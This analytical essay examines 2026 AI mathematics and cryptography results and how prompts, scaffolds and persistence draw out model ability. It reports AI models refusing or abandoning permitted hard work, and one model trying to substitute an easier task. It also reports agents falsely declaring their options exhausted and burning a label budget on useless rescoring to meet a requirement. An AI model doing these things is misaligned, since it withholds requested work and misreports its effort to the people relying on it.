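Anthropic's approach used more scaffolding. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes a system that Anthropic's team had built after AI solved a different Erdős problem, number 1196. Several isolated instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running Claude as an agent, receive the problem and develop possible approaches. One instance then passes a summary of these to further instances, which again work independently. It is unclear from the article whether "isolated" included blocking internet access, which matters because the problem's solution was already public.

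Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, called the result a "cute, simple proof" and a sign of "serious overhang". Overhang here means ability that models have but nobody has yet drawn out, so he was in effect claiming a large elicitation gap. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had checked OpenAI's proof, called Mythos's result "a bit worse".

The proof on Anthropic's website, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, makes clear why. (The document doesn't name a model, but it is presumably the version that, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up.) It proves that infinitely many n satisfy

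u(n) ≥ n^(1 + c·log log log n / log log n).

The extra factor of log log log n grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds any constant C, and the 1946 version is false. But the exponent still tends to 1, so the published proof does not settle the prize version and would not have earned Erdős's $500.

Its method also differs from OpenAI's in that it gets its steps of length 1 from units, the elements of a number system whose reciprocals also belong to the system. The Gaussian integers have only four units, but the systems in this proof have infinitely many that can serve as steps. However, the region has to grow with the degree d. The number of points grows roughly like d^(4d), while the guaranteed number of neighbours per point grows only like (log d)^(d/4). In OpenAI's construction, both grow exponentially in d, which is why it keeps its gain.

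Tao's post attributes another construction to work with Mythos. The construction uses number systems generated by the square roots of many primes and needs less algebraic number theory.

| Construction | Exponent minus 1 | Disproves the 1946 version? | Disproves the prize version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | c / log log n | No | No |
| Proof on Anthropic's website | c·log log log n / log log n | Yes | No |
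| Mythos construction in Tao's post | c / log log log n | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's model | a fixed δ > 0 | Yes | Yes |

Readers can check the weaker disproof by computer. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes in Lean a one-page argument by L. Alpöge, which also uses square roots of primes. Claude and two other AI systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex, produced the formalization in one working day in June.

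The difference between the versions is easy to overstate when comparing the models. OpenAI's prompt asked only about the 1946 version, so the proof on Anthropic's website would have fully answered it, and OpenAI's model proved more than it was asked to. The Decoder says that Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution, which would remove the difference, but gives no details of that run. Tao points out that adding Golod and Shafarevich's number systems to the Mythos construction recovers OpenAI's full result. He can easily imagine a history in which people or AI found the weaker construction first and then strengthened it.

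### Why two laboratories might agree

Perhaps both companies' models became good enough at about the same time. If so, any model of similar strength should solve the problem without being told the outcome, and older models should mostly fail with the same prompt and budget. Both companies' models should also solve other open problems at around the same time. The Decoder reports that Mythos "frequently" took a different route from OpenAI's model, which suggests several successful runs rather than a single fluke. But it gives no count of failures and no results for older Claude models. The hypergraph problem allows a better comparison because Epoch AI gave six models the same prompt and scaffold.

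Anthropic also had an advantage that OpenAI did not, because its staff knew that the conjecture had been disproved. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers, in his comments in Alon and colleagues' paper, treats "look for a counterexample" as the first in a series of hints that would lead an expert to the proof. He argues that this hint gives more information than the one bit needed to choose between two equally likely answers, because hardly anyone thought the conjecture was false. Someone who gave it a 5% chance of being false would learn about 4.3 bits from finding out that it was. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

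If knowledge of the outcome explains the agreement, telling a model that the conjecture is false should raise its success rate sharply. A direct test would give one model the same budget with each of three prompts: OpenAI's neutral wording, that wording plus a note that somebody has settled the question, and that wording plus a note that the conjecture is false. The second prompt would measure the effect of believing the problem can be solved, without supplying any mathematics.

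Even a neutral prompt would not remove the effect on the people involved. They chose this problem out of hundreds, and they may have let the system run longer than on a problem that might be hopeless. But the direction alone isn't enough for everybody. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor to the paper, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields and failed. He considered only families of bounded degree, because increasing the degree struck him as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

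Contamination would be a more damaging explanation. OpenAI's proof was public, so Mythos might have read it. If Mythos copied it, the two proofs should be similar, and a model trained before 20 May should fail without web access. The proof on Anthropic's website counts against wholesale copying because it uses a different source of unit steps and reaches a weaker conclusion. A model with access to the full solution would have little reason to prove a weaker result. OpenAI's model had considered using units in the kind of number system it eventually used, but correctly rejected them because that kind has too few. The proof on Anthropic's website avoids this problem by using another kind of number system.

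A smaller leak is harder to rule out. Both proofs rely on Golod and Shafarevich's method, which OpenAI's announcement mentions by name. A sentence from a news report, "the counterexample comes from number fields of growing degree", would be a powerful hint but leave plenty of room for a different proof. This concern applies more to the run that reportedly found OpenAI's own solution than to the one that produced something new. Transcripts showing where number fields first came up, and a record of what the instances could access, would largely settle the question.

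The two models could also have converged because they learned from the same mathematics. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, by Golod and Shafarevich, and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood observes that ChatGPT is in some sense "familiar" with all of this literature, although the AI's paper does not cite it properly. If this explanation is right, different companies' models should succeed on the same problems, those whose necessary ideas are already in print, and fail on those that need a new idea. Their proofs should also show shared habits.

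The evidence on that last point is mixed. Both proofs use the same rare tool, but OpenAI's model built its fields in steps whose degrees are powers of 3, while the proof on Anthropic's website uses powers of 2. Alon and colleagues found powers of 3 slightly more awkward. The cleanest test would be to remove the relevant papers from a model's training data, but that is hardly practical. It would be more realistic to compare many problems, sorted in advance by whether experts think the ingredients for a proof exist. Shared literature and shared ability aren't competing explanations anyway, because knowing a great deal of mathematics is part of being good at it.

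The problem may also have been easier than its reputation suggested. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made this point to Scientific American about the graph theory conjecture. Once a problem is known to be hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, which partly preserves its reputation. He expects more "hard" problems for which AI finds "easy" solutions. If this is the explanation, success is weaker evidence of how advanced the models are. Weaker models should also be able to solve the problem, as should human experts once they try the right approach.

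Wood thinks that if the mathematicians on the companion paper had come together a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Bloom says a human solver would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a willingness to try to disprove the conjecture, confidence that generalising Erdős's construction would work, and enough class field theory to finish. This combination was unlikely, though each part is plausible by itself.

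Sutherland's mechanism doesn't fit this case perfectly, because people worked on the unit distance problem for decades rather than neglecting it, though mostly in the wrong direction. They also faced a mathematical obstacle. Sawin explains that if you replace the Gaussian integers with any fixed larger system and let the number of primes grow, you only get back Erdős's bound. The improvement appears only when the degree of the system grows, so a sensible mathematician who tried a few examples would have seen no reason to continue.

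To measure whether a problem was "easier than it looked", Gowers suggests rating its proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The score could be 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs once given them. The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could search all 2^k possible sequences of k bits. For the unit distance proof, his hints include to look for a counterexample, then to generalise the best known construction, and then to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that the complete list would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about the number of distinct distances between points.

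Researchers could give the same hints, one at a time, to several generations of models trained before 20 May 2026 and cut off from the web. If old models succeed after the first hint, the problem was easy and people were looking in the wrong direction. If the old models need all three hints while the newest need none, the newer models have gained a real ability. Publicly released models would be best, because outsiders could repeat the runs.

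As things stand, wholesale copying is the least likely explanation for the published Mythos proof. Knowledge of the outcome almost certainly affected Anthropic's decision to run this problem, and may have affected the model too. That only partly weakens the claim of overhang, because even if Mythos needed to be told that the conjecture was false, one sentence was enough to elicit a disproof that mathematicians had missed for 80 years.

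### One model, two teams

A case from July 2026 has the opposite strengths. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two papers on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read later with the key. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions. Both papers claimed an efficient scheme without such assumptions and credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

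Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier. He had the model work in two-hour stretches, checked its progress after each one and redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two campuses of the University of California, used a custom scaffold that helps models propose and criticise solutions. The papers were submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart.

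Neither paper was public when the teams discovered the overlap, so neither team could have been influenced by the other's success. This rules out the explanation that would most weaken the Anthropic result. A person steering the model by hand and an elaborate scaffold both worked, which suggests that the model's ability on this problem did not depend on one style of elicitation.

But two successes with one model are no evidence that other companies' models could do the same. Two runs of one model share training data and blind spots, so they should agree more often than runs of two unrelated models would. The teams also did not choose the problem independently, because Ragavan and Sahai had both heard it in the same talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Anyone else in the audience who tried it and failed would not have submitted a paper.

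Just before posting, Ananth remembered having seen the model's first proposed scheme somewhere. The cryptographer Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier in the year. The new papers added a proof that it gave the stronger security that researchers wanted. Broadbent said that in hindsight it was an obvious thing to look into.

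## What the published prompts asked for

Ragavan steered his model by hand, so a reader of his encryption paper may wonder how much of the mathematics came from him. The best way to find out how much a person contributed is to read their prompts. The prompts for several well-known results of 2026 are public, and much of their text would make sense to someone who knew no mathematics.

Besides stating the problem, a prompt can do five things: make the model more likely to treat the problem as solvable, set a minimum effort, put several agents to work in parallel, require checks, and supply mathematical hints. Only the hints help with the mathematics itself. The other four affect whether the model tries, how long it keeps going, how widely it searches, and how many of its own mistakes it catches.

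A reader can tell the two apart by removing the problem statement and checking whether the remaining text could be used unchanged with another problem. "Work on this for eight hours" could, but "try number systems of growing degree" couldn't. A tester could add reusable text to every problem in a benchmark without knowing how to solve any of them, so any improvement from it counts as part of the elicitation gap.

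### The cycle double cover prompt

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and says that every graph without a bridge has a cycle double cover. A graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal cuts off part of the graph. A cycle double cover is a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, the boundaries of a cube's six faces form one, because each edge borders two faces. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* recounts that the same idea works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. A graph with a bridge can't have a cycle double cover, because a loop that crossed the bridge would have no way back.

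OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains the full text, which is well over a page long and does all five things.

| Function | Instructions in the prompt | Would they serve unchanged for another problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility belief | Assume that a complete affirmative proof exists; do not answer that the problem is open | Only for a conjecture that is true |
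| Minimum effort | Spend at least eight hours; do not return a partial result | Yes |
| Parallel agents | Use up to 64 at once on different approaches, and don't tell most of them which approach is the favourite | Yes |
| Checks | Have adversarial agents examine every candidate proof for seven listed faults | The instruction would, the list wouldn't |
| Mathematical hints | The conjecture is true; approaches to explore include flows, transition systems and embeddings | No |

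The instruction to assume a proof appears under two functions because it works as encouragement, since it implies that a solution exists, and as a hint that the conjecture is true. Nobody had proved the cycle double cover conjecture beforehand, so the hint was a guess. The same instruction would have misled the model on the unit distance problem, where the conjecture was false. A tester who wanted the encouragement without the hint could run two versions, one assuming a proof and one assuming a counterexample, using twice the compute.

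The list of faults also draws on knowledge of how attempted proofs of this conjecture tend to go wrong. For example, the agents had to look out for closed walks that repeat an edge and so aren't cycles, and for arguments that depend on an unstated assumption equivalent to the conjecture. This is mathematical help, though it helps the model reject bad proofs more than find a good one.

Most of the remaining text is advice on managing a research team. The lead agent had to keep a register of approaches and move agents elsewhere when too many converged on one idea. If an approach ended in an unproved lemma as hard as the conjecture, the lead agent had to mark it as blocked and reopen it only for a genuinely new idea. Other agents had to return concrete lemmas or counterexamples rather than status reports. This advice would suit a prompt about any open problem, and it may have been used for others.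 One line forbids searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", and "benchmark" would be an odd word in a prompt written only for a 50-year-old conjecture.

Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in the effort. The magazine also reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a problem by pointing to the people who failed to solve it. The prompt's instruction not to answer that the conjecture is open is consistent with this.

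The prompt demanded eight hours, but the run took just under an hour with 64 agents in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The demand may still have discouraged the agents from giving up early, or the model may have counted the agents' combined time, which could have been as much as 64 hours. It may also have had no effect. OpenAI published the prompt that worked, but no results from a run without the demand.

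Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, The Decoder reports. This is partly a complaint about credit, because according to Scientific American the proof follows and combines methods that people had already tried and gets a bit more out of them, so those people deserve a mention. The lack of citations also matters for judging the prompt, because human mathematics can reach a model in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol had presumably learned much of the literature during training, and OpenAI let it search the web for background and standard theorems. Citations would show which steps were already in print and which the model added. Their absence doesn't affect how much credit the prompt deserves, though, since a model given only the bare conjecture would have learned the same literature.

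### Asking for a counterexample

Dmitry Rybin, who had recently finished a PhD, used a much shorter prompt. In July 2026 he announced that GPT-5.6 Pro had found a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which had been open for about 30 years.

The conjecture concerns a supplier who sends several orders through a network. A plan that splits each order among several routes can be cheap and keep every link within its capacity, but sometimes each order must take a single route. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved that the supplier can always switch from a split plan to a single-route plan without raising the load on any link by more than the size of the largest order. Goemans conjectured that the supplier can do this without paying more.

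Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, checked Rybin's example with Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. It has three orders, of 15, 10 and 15 units. Each can take a free route or a paid route, and sending the whole order by the paid route costs 30 in every case. The split plan sends 5, 4 and 5 units by the free routes, which are shares of 1/3, 2/5 and 1/3. The rest pays, so the cost is

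30 × (2/3 + 3/5 + 2/3) = 30 × 29/15 = 58.

If every order travels whole, each costs either 0 or 30, so a whole plan can match 58 only if at most one order pays. Three shared links, called A, B and C here, prevent this. All three free routes use A and B, the free routes of the second and third orders also use C, and the third order's paid route uses A. The split plan puts 24, 14 and 9 units on these links. The largest order is 15, so a whole plan may put at most 39, 29 and 24 on them. The possibilities are:

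- If nobody pays, A carries 40 units and the limit is 39.
- If only the first order pays, C carries 25 and the limit is 24.
- If only the second order pays, B carries 30 and the limit is 29.
- If only the third order pays, A still carries 40 and the limit is 39.

Each plan breaks a limit by one unit. At least two orders therefore incur a cost, for a total of at least 60, so the conjecture is false. Anyone can check this in a few minutes, although finding the numbers took 30 years.

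Zucker's *You Should Do a Breakthrough* reproduces the four messages Rybin sent. The first asked for a counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case" and told the model that it "should do a breakthrough" and find a structured example. The second asked it to continue until it had a complete counterexample. The third asked for a clear strategy based on a deeper understanding of the problem, and the fourth complained that there had been enough partial results.

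Zucker concludes that Rybin needed no meaningful domain knowledge to write these messages, though his background probably helped him choose the problem. That is nearly right, since the last three would work for almost any conjecture someone hoped to refute. But the first contains two hints, to look for a counterexample and to look outside planar graphs. The first hint also shows a weakness in the test. You can send "find a counterexample" unchanged about any conjecture, but it is good advice only if the conjecture is false, so reusable text must also remain correct for the next problem.

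A prompt by Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't name a problem. Zucker quotes it in full. Hempstead gave ChatGPT 5.6 Pro a link to a list of graph theory conjectures, asked it to pick an unsolved one and refute it, wished it good luck, and took a nap. The model found a counterexample to number 91, which had been open for about 22 years. The prompt didn't tell the model that any particular conjecture was false, and the model could look through the list for one that seemed likely to be. However, the problem may not have been very difficult, since an entry on a long list can stay open for 22 years without anybody trying very hard to solve it.

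### Keeping Claude on the AES problem

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a model that gave up at first. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and cryptographers regularly study weakened versions with fewer than its full ten rounds of scrambling. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best published analysis of one such version. The eventual result applies to seven rounds and has no practical effect on the real cipher.

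A researcher built a scaffold in which Claude could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment. The first runs produced nothing. Anthropic says Claude wouldn't engage with the problem, claiming that progress was impossible. The messages it quotes don't quite match that account. In one, Claude reported finding nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", which suggests that it had looked for easy attacks and then stopped. It's hard to tell from the messages whether Claude didn't try or stopped too early.

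The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and that they need a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote the scaffold so that it called for genuinely novel ideas, and soon had some for the six-round version. The researcher asked why it wasn't attempting seven rounds. After that Claude worked for days with only three substantive messages:

1. A few hours in, Claude was still searching for simple attacks. The researcher wrote that the goal was new attacks, from a model as good as a top researcher.
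2. The next morning, Claude wanted to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher refused.
3. That night, the researcher repeated that they weren't looking for low-hanging fruit.

Claude found the key idea about three days later. Apart from the choice of seven rounds, the messages contain no cryptography, and they would work for another problem if the name of the cipher were changed. They were mainly meant to stop Claude from settling for an easier task, one of the failures that METR's guidelines describe. Rybin's complaint about partial results had the same purpose, as did OpenAI's statements in both the unit distance and cycle double cover prompts that partial progress doesn't count. Discouraging easier or partial results is the most common element of the published prompts, more common than praise or parallel agents.

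The same model failed before some encouragement and succeeded after it, a comparison that other cases lack, but the encouragement wasn't the only change. Claude had also rewritten its own scaffold, the target had moved to seven rounds, and the successful run was very large. By the end Claude had produced about a billion output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), at a total cost of roughly $100,000. The standard budget for one run on Epoch AI's open problems is a million output tokens, a thousandth of that amount, and the same messages might have achieved nothing within it.

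Checking the work also took a lot of human time. Two Anthropic researchers, who are not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to gain confidence in a method that Claude had found in a week. Instructing a model to check its work doesn't remove the need for this human effort when the people instructing it can't easily judge the result themselves.

Anthropic's other main result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack also cost about $100,000 and took 60 hours. The operator mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two of the several agents working together explored the idea that proved key. One rejected it too soon as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work. So running agents in parallel can do more than speed up the search. If agents differ in what they believe is feasible, one may rescue an idea that another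 has dropped, without any encouragement from a person.

### Wording and persistence

In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Sean Goedecke (2026) generalizes from the AES messages, which Anthropic published with their typos. He argues that awkward wording doesn't matter much if a model can do the task, and that models are held back because they underestimate themselves. He advises users to keep reminding the model of the hard task, refuse easier substitutes and reassure it that it is more capable than it thinks.

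He supports this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten. A 2025 paper from Apple argued that reasoning models couldn't reliably solve the puzzle beyond eight disks. Goedecke objects that the models refused to continue past eight. DeepSeek-R1, for example, calculated that ten disks would take 1,023 moves and then called it impossible to write them out, although a language model can write a thousand short lines.

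Some of this is persuasive, but "wording" can mean either the spelling and style of a prompt or what it tells the model about the task, which includes reassurance. Spelling and style seem to have made no difference in the AES case, while what the prompt told the model may have made a lot. Style can matter elsewhere, and *Same Question, Different Answers* found that paraphrasing a test question can change whether a model gets it right. However, a model has less chance to recover from a bad start on a question with one short answer than in a week of research.

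His claim also applies only to tasks that the model can do, and whether it can do a task is usually what a tester wants to find out. In one of his own experiments, Goedecke gave the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, to a small Qwen model whose internals had been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. The model made a real attempt instead of refusing, but it failed about halfway, which showed a limit in its ability.

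Each follow-up message also gives the model more test-time compute, so persistence can help even if the wording doesn't. Suppose each of Rybin's four messages started a search with an independent 20% chance of success. At least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, even if the last three were just the word "continue". Real follow-ups aren't independent, since the model can build on its earlier work or get stuck in it. But the calculation shows why success on the fourth message is not evidence that the message was well written.

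The same uncertainty applies to people who seem to be good at prompting. Liam Price, who obtained the hypergraph solution with Barreto, later got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve Erdős problem 1196. His two successes on unrelated problems could come from a reusable way of prompting or from trying a great many problems.

Goedecke predicts that the difficulty will eventually go away as models come across reports of AI discoveries, in training or while searching the web, and become more willing to attempt hard problems. Discoveries would then speed up even if the models' underlying ability stayed the same. If he is right, this willingness will also raise scores under default prompts and close part of the elicitation gap, so the higher scores would overstate how much the models had improved at mathematics.

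### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI relied less on human prompting as 2026 went on. In February, for the first batch of First Proof problems, its staff suggested strategies for the model to retry and chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes an updated report in which a simple prompting strategy replaced the human prompting.

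In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model produced them for under $2,000 each. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then said that the public Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Fable had no internet access and worked autonomously from a generic prompt. A generic prompt is reusable by definition, so this is some of the better evidence that reusable text is enough. But OpenAI had already selected problems that a model could solve, so Fable was much more likely to solve these than ten random open problems.

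The release of 6 October was far larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) explains the two figures that circulated: OpenAI published 722 papers and organised them into 372 groups, one for each result. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was 9.3%. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would give 18%, but that counts papers instead of results.

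Even the 9.3% figure includes partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems posed. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. Only 78 are counterexamples, so the method isn't limited to the kind of problem Rybin and Hempstead chose.

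*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. The average October result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this much compute costs $100 to $1,000.

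These averages cover only the attempts that produced results. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, OpenAI spent 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each result and 51 for each full solution. That would still be little time, but it's more than ten times the advertised figure.

The short October prompt does not show that the 64 agents and the long list of instructions in the cycle double cover prompt were unnecessary. The October model was a newer one that OpenAI had not released, and it may not need as much management as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have learned in training to persist, search widely and check its work, in which case it would do so without detailed instructions. OpenAI could also have sent the same prompt many times, so "one prompt" does not necessarily mean one attempt.

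Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the proofs come with their prompts, so the contents of most prompts are unknown. OpenAI's announcement lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of compute and statistics on attempted problems, but it doesn't mention prompts. People are unlikely to have written mathematical hints for 4,000 problems by hand, but a model could have, and AI did write the prompt for the unit distance problem. The phrase "a single prompt" describes only the number of messages the model received, so readers can't know how much help those messages contained until OpenAI publishes the rest.

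### Two missing numbers

To know how much a prompt contributed, we need the model's success rates with and without it. Case reports rarely give either rate. Rybin published one successful conversation, and OpenAI published one successful cycle double cover prompt. Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's August results didn't include the number of problems on which it had spent $2,000 without success.

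For the cycle double cover conjecture, the missing runs would be fairly easy to do. OpenAI could give GPT-5.6 Sol the bare conjecture ten or twenty times, with the same 64 agents and no web access, and run the full prompt equally often. Each run might take only an hour or so, and the model finished training before the proof existed. If the bare conjecture produced a proof just as often, the page of instructions made no difference. If it never did, OpenAI could restore the instructions one function at a time, starting with the sentence that tells the model a proof exists. Epoch AI hopes to do something similar on its own open problems by copying techniques from recent AI discoveries.

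## Controlled comparisons of prompts and scaffolds

Several groups have compared results from the same model while changing only the elicitation, a comparison that the published prompts lack. They mostly used tasks other than famous open problems, because a difference between two very low success rates takes hundreds of runs to detect. A few small changes doubled or tripled a score, while some elaborate ones had no effect.

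### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

The most detailed experiment on prompts uses poems. *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, from the company Fulcrum Research, describes a task in which an AI agent has to infer how a judge scores poems. The judge is another model with a scoring guide that the agent never sees. The agent writes a prompt, a third model writes poems from it, and the judge scores them. Each score, or "label", uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The agent uses the scores to revise its prompt and tries again, and only the prompt it finally submits counts.

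In June 2026 Fulcrum tested ways to make agents better at this. Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in most runs and also did the judging, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. Fulcrum ran each method several times with each of five judges, which had different scoring guides. The best combination of prompt and scaffold roughly doubled the final score at every budget. Picking the best of several methods inflates the result a little, but the score rose with all five judges, so luck can't explain much of it.

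Fulcrum splits performance into efficiency, which is how much the agent's score improves per label, and propensity, which is how much of the budget the agent uses before it stops. An agent that improves by r per label and stops after L labels gains roughly r × L, so a tester can try to raise either r or L. Propensity was a problem at large budgets, because the agents used more labels in total when given more, but a much smaller share of what they had.

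The most effective message told the agent three things about the task: it could learn the judge's preferences from the feedback, some prompt would score about 9 on the judge's scale, and a prompt scoring about 4 was therefore far from the best. With a budget of 1,000 labels, adding only the sentence saying that the preferences could be learned raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on Fulcrum's normalised scale, a larger gain than Opus made.

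With the prompt, the agents used no more labels than before but got more out of each one. In the runs with 10,000 labels, Opus stopped after fewer labels than without the prompt, wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens, and ended with a higher score.

This is the best evidence so far that believing a task is feasible affects results, but the message also contains information. Without it, an agent stuck at 4 can't tell whether it has reached the maximum or could go much higher. Fulcrum also tried a long system prompt that urged the agent to try hard but gave no details of the task, and it didn't help. So the facts about the task probably did more than the encouragement. Fulcrum could supply those facts because it had built the judges, but nobody can supply them for a conjecture that may be false.

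Attempts to force the agents to do more went badly. One scaffold answered every submission with an order to work harder and keep improving. In 13 of 15 runs at the largest budget, the agent declared that it had nothing left to try and stopped requesting labels with, on average, more than half the budget unused. One agent said it had "exhausted all productive avenues of optimization" after using 3,400 of its 10,000 labels, with a prompt that scored below 6. Another scaffold withheld the final scoring until the agent had used 95% of its labels. The agents used them up by having old prompts scored again in huge batches, which taught them very little.

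Replacing the agent after each submission worked much better. The software shut the agent down and started a new one in the same workspace, with the saved prompt, a summary by its predecessor and all the earlier scores. Summarising the conversation every 40,000 tokens also worked well. Both methods shorten the text the model has to read, and Fulcrum suspects this affects how much effort the model puts in.

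In the runs with 1,000 labels, Fulcrum told each agent that it had only 200 and replaced it when those ran out. With these replacements and frequent summaries, the runs used about 2.4 times as many tokens as those with the prompt alone. The agents improved at about the same rate per token as with the prompt alone, but kept improving for longer. A tester who limits labels would therefore credit the whole gain to the scaffold, including much that a tester who limits tokens would credit to test-time compute.

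### Pushing harder on mathematics

*Math Self-Doubt* (Sai, 2026) is the closest test in mathematics of whether a model's belief that a problem can be solved affects its performance, but it is very small. Sai gave a small Qwen model the same solvable problems with different introductions, including one that said the problem might be open or unsolved. In the first run, that introduction seemed to make the model less accurate, but a follow-up run showed that much of the effect came from the prompt format and the way the software extracted answers. An added sentence can change whether the grader finds an answer, even if the model's reasoning is just as good. A small model answering short questions is also probably a poor guide to one that works on a conjecture for days.

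Some developers write the belief into their scaffolds anyway. *h1* (2026) describes a system that writes Lean proofs, and its prompt tells the model to treat every target as a problem it has not solved "YET". The prompt cites the statistician George Dantzig, who arrived late to a class, mistook two famous unsolved problems for homework and solved them. Such a prompt may well help, but a proof from a system that uses one can't show that the prompt helped. The same is true of the cycle double cover proof, although Scientific American wrote that all it took was telling the AI not to give up.

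One case from February 2026 resembles Fulcrum's failed orders to work harder. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes agents working on the first batch of First Proof problems. On the sixth problem, an agent spent eight hours in a routine called TryHarder, always using the same approach, without finding a proof. It was then asked what kind of problem this was and made to list the levels at which it could attack it. Within fifteen minutes it had an elementary proof. The question contained no mathematics and could be asked about any problem. But the agent already had eight hours of partial results, and nobody tested whether it would have found the proof in another fifteen minutes without the question.

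Whether a fresh start helps should depend on how the model is failing. *QED* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for open problems, found that models drop a proof plan as soon as a step gets hard and switch to a superficially different one, without settling anything. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes nearly the opposite failure. Its system, which pairs an author with a critic, attempted open problems collected from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, at about $213 per problem. It often kept patching the same gap without getting closer to a complete proof, although this diagnosis comes from a model's reading of the logs. A new agent might help a run that is stuck on one gap, but it would probably make plan-switching worse unless the notes it inherits identify which plans are still viable.

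### Memory in a puzzle benchmark

OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. These puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by acting. For each level a model completes, the scorer divides a typical human's number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. Finishing the same levels with 41% fewer actions would raise the score by about as much, so the increase needn't mean that the model solved three times as many levels. It did get further in at least one game, where it solved all six levels. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

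In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had examined 160 recorded games. Both models scored below half a percent at the time. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's games. The model thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. Without its earlier private reasoning, it had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes.

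When its reasoning was kept and its older history was summarised, the model thought less before each move and used about a sixth as many output tokens. Extra test-time compute therefore can't explain the result, which makes it easier to interpret than Fulcrum's. OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for the two settings, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

ARC Prize used such a bare harness because overfitting a harness to the benchmark makes the score partly a measure of its designers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, distinguishes two ways of overfitting. A developer can build a harness around particular games or build in strategies for this type of game in general. To show how far the first approach can go, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

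The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested these harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. A tester who had seen only one of these games would have reported either a very large elicitation gap or none, depending on the game.

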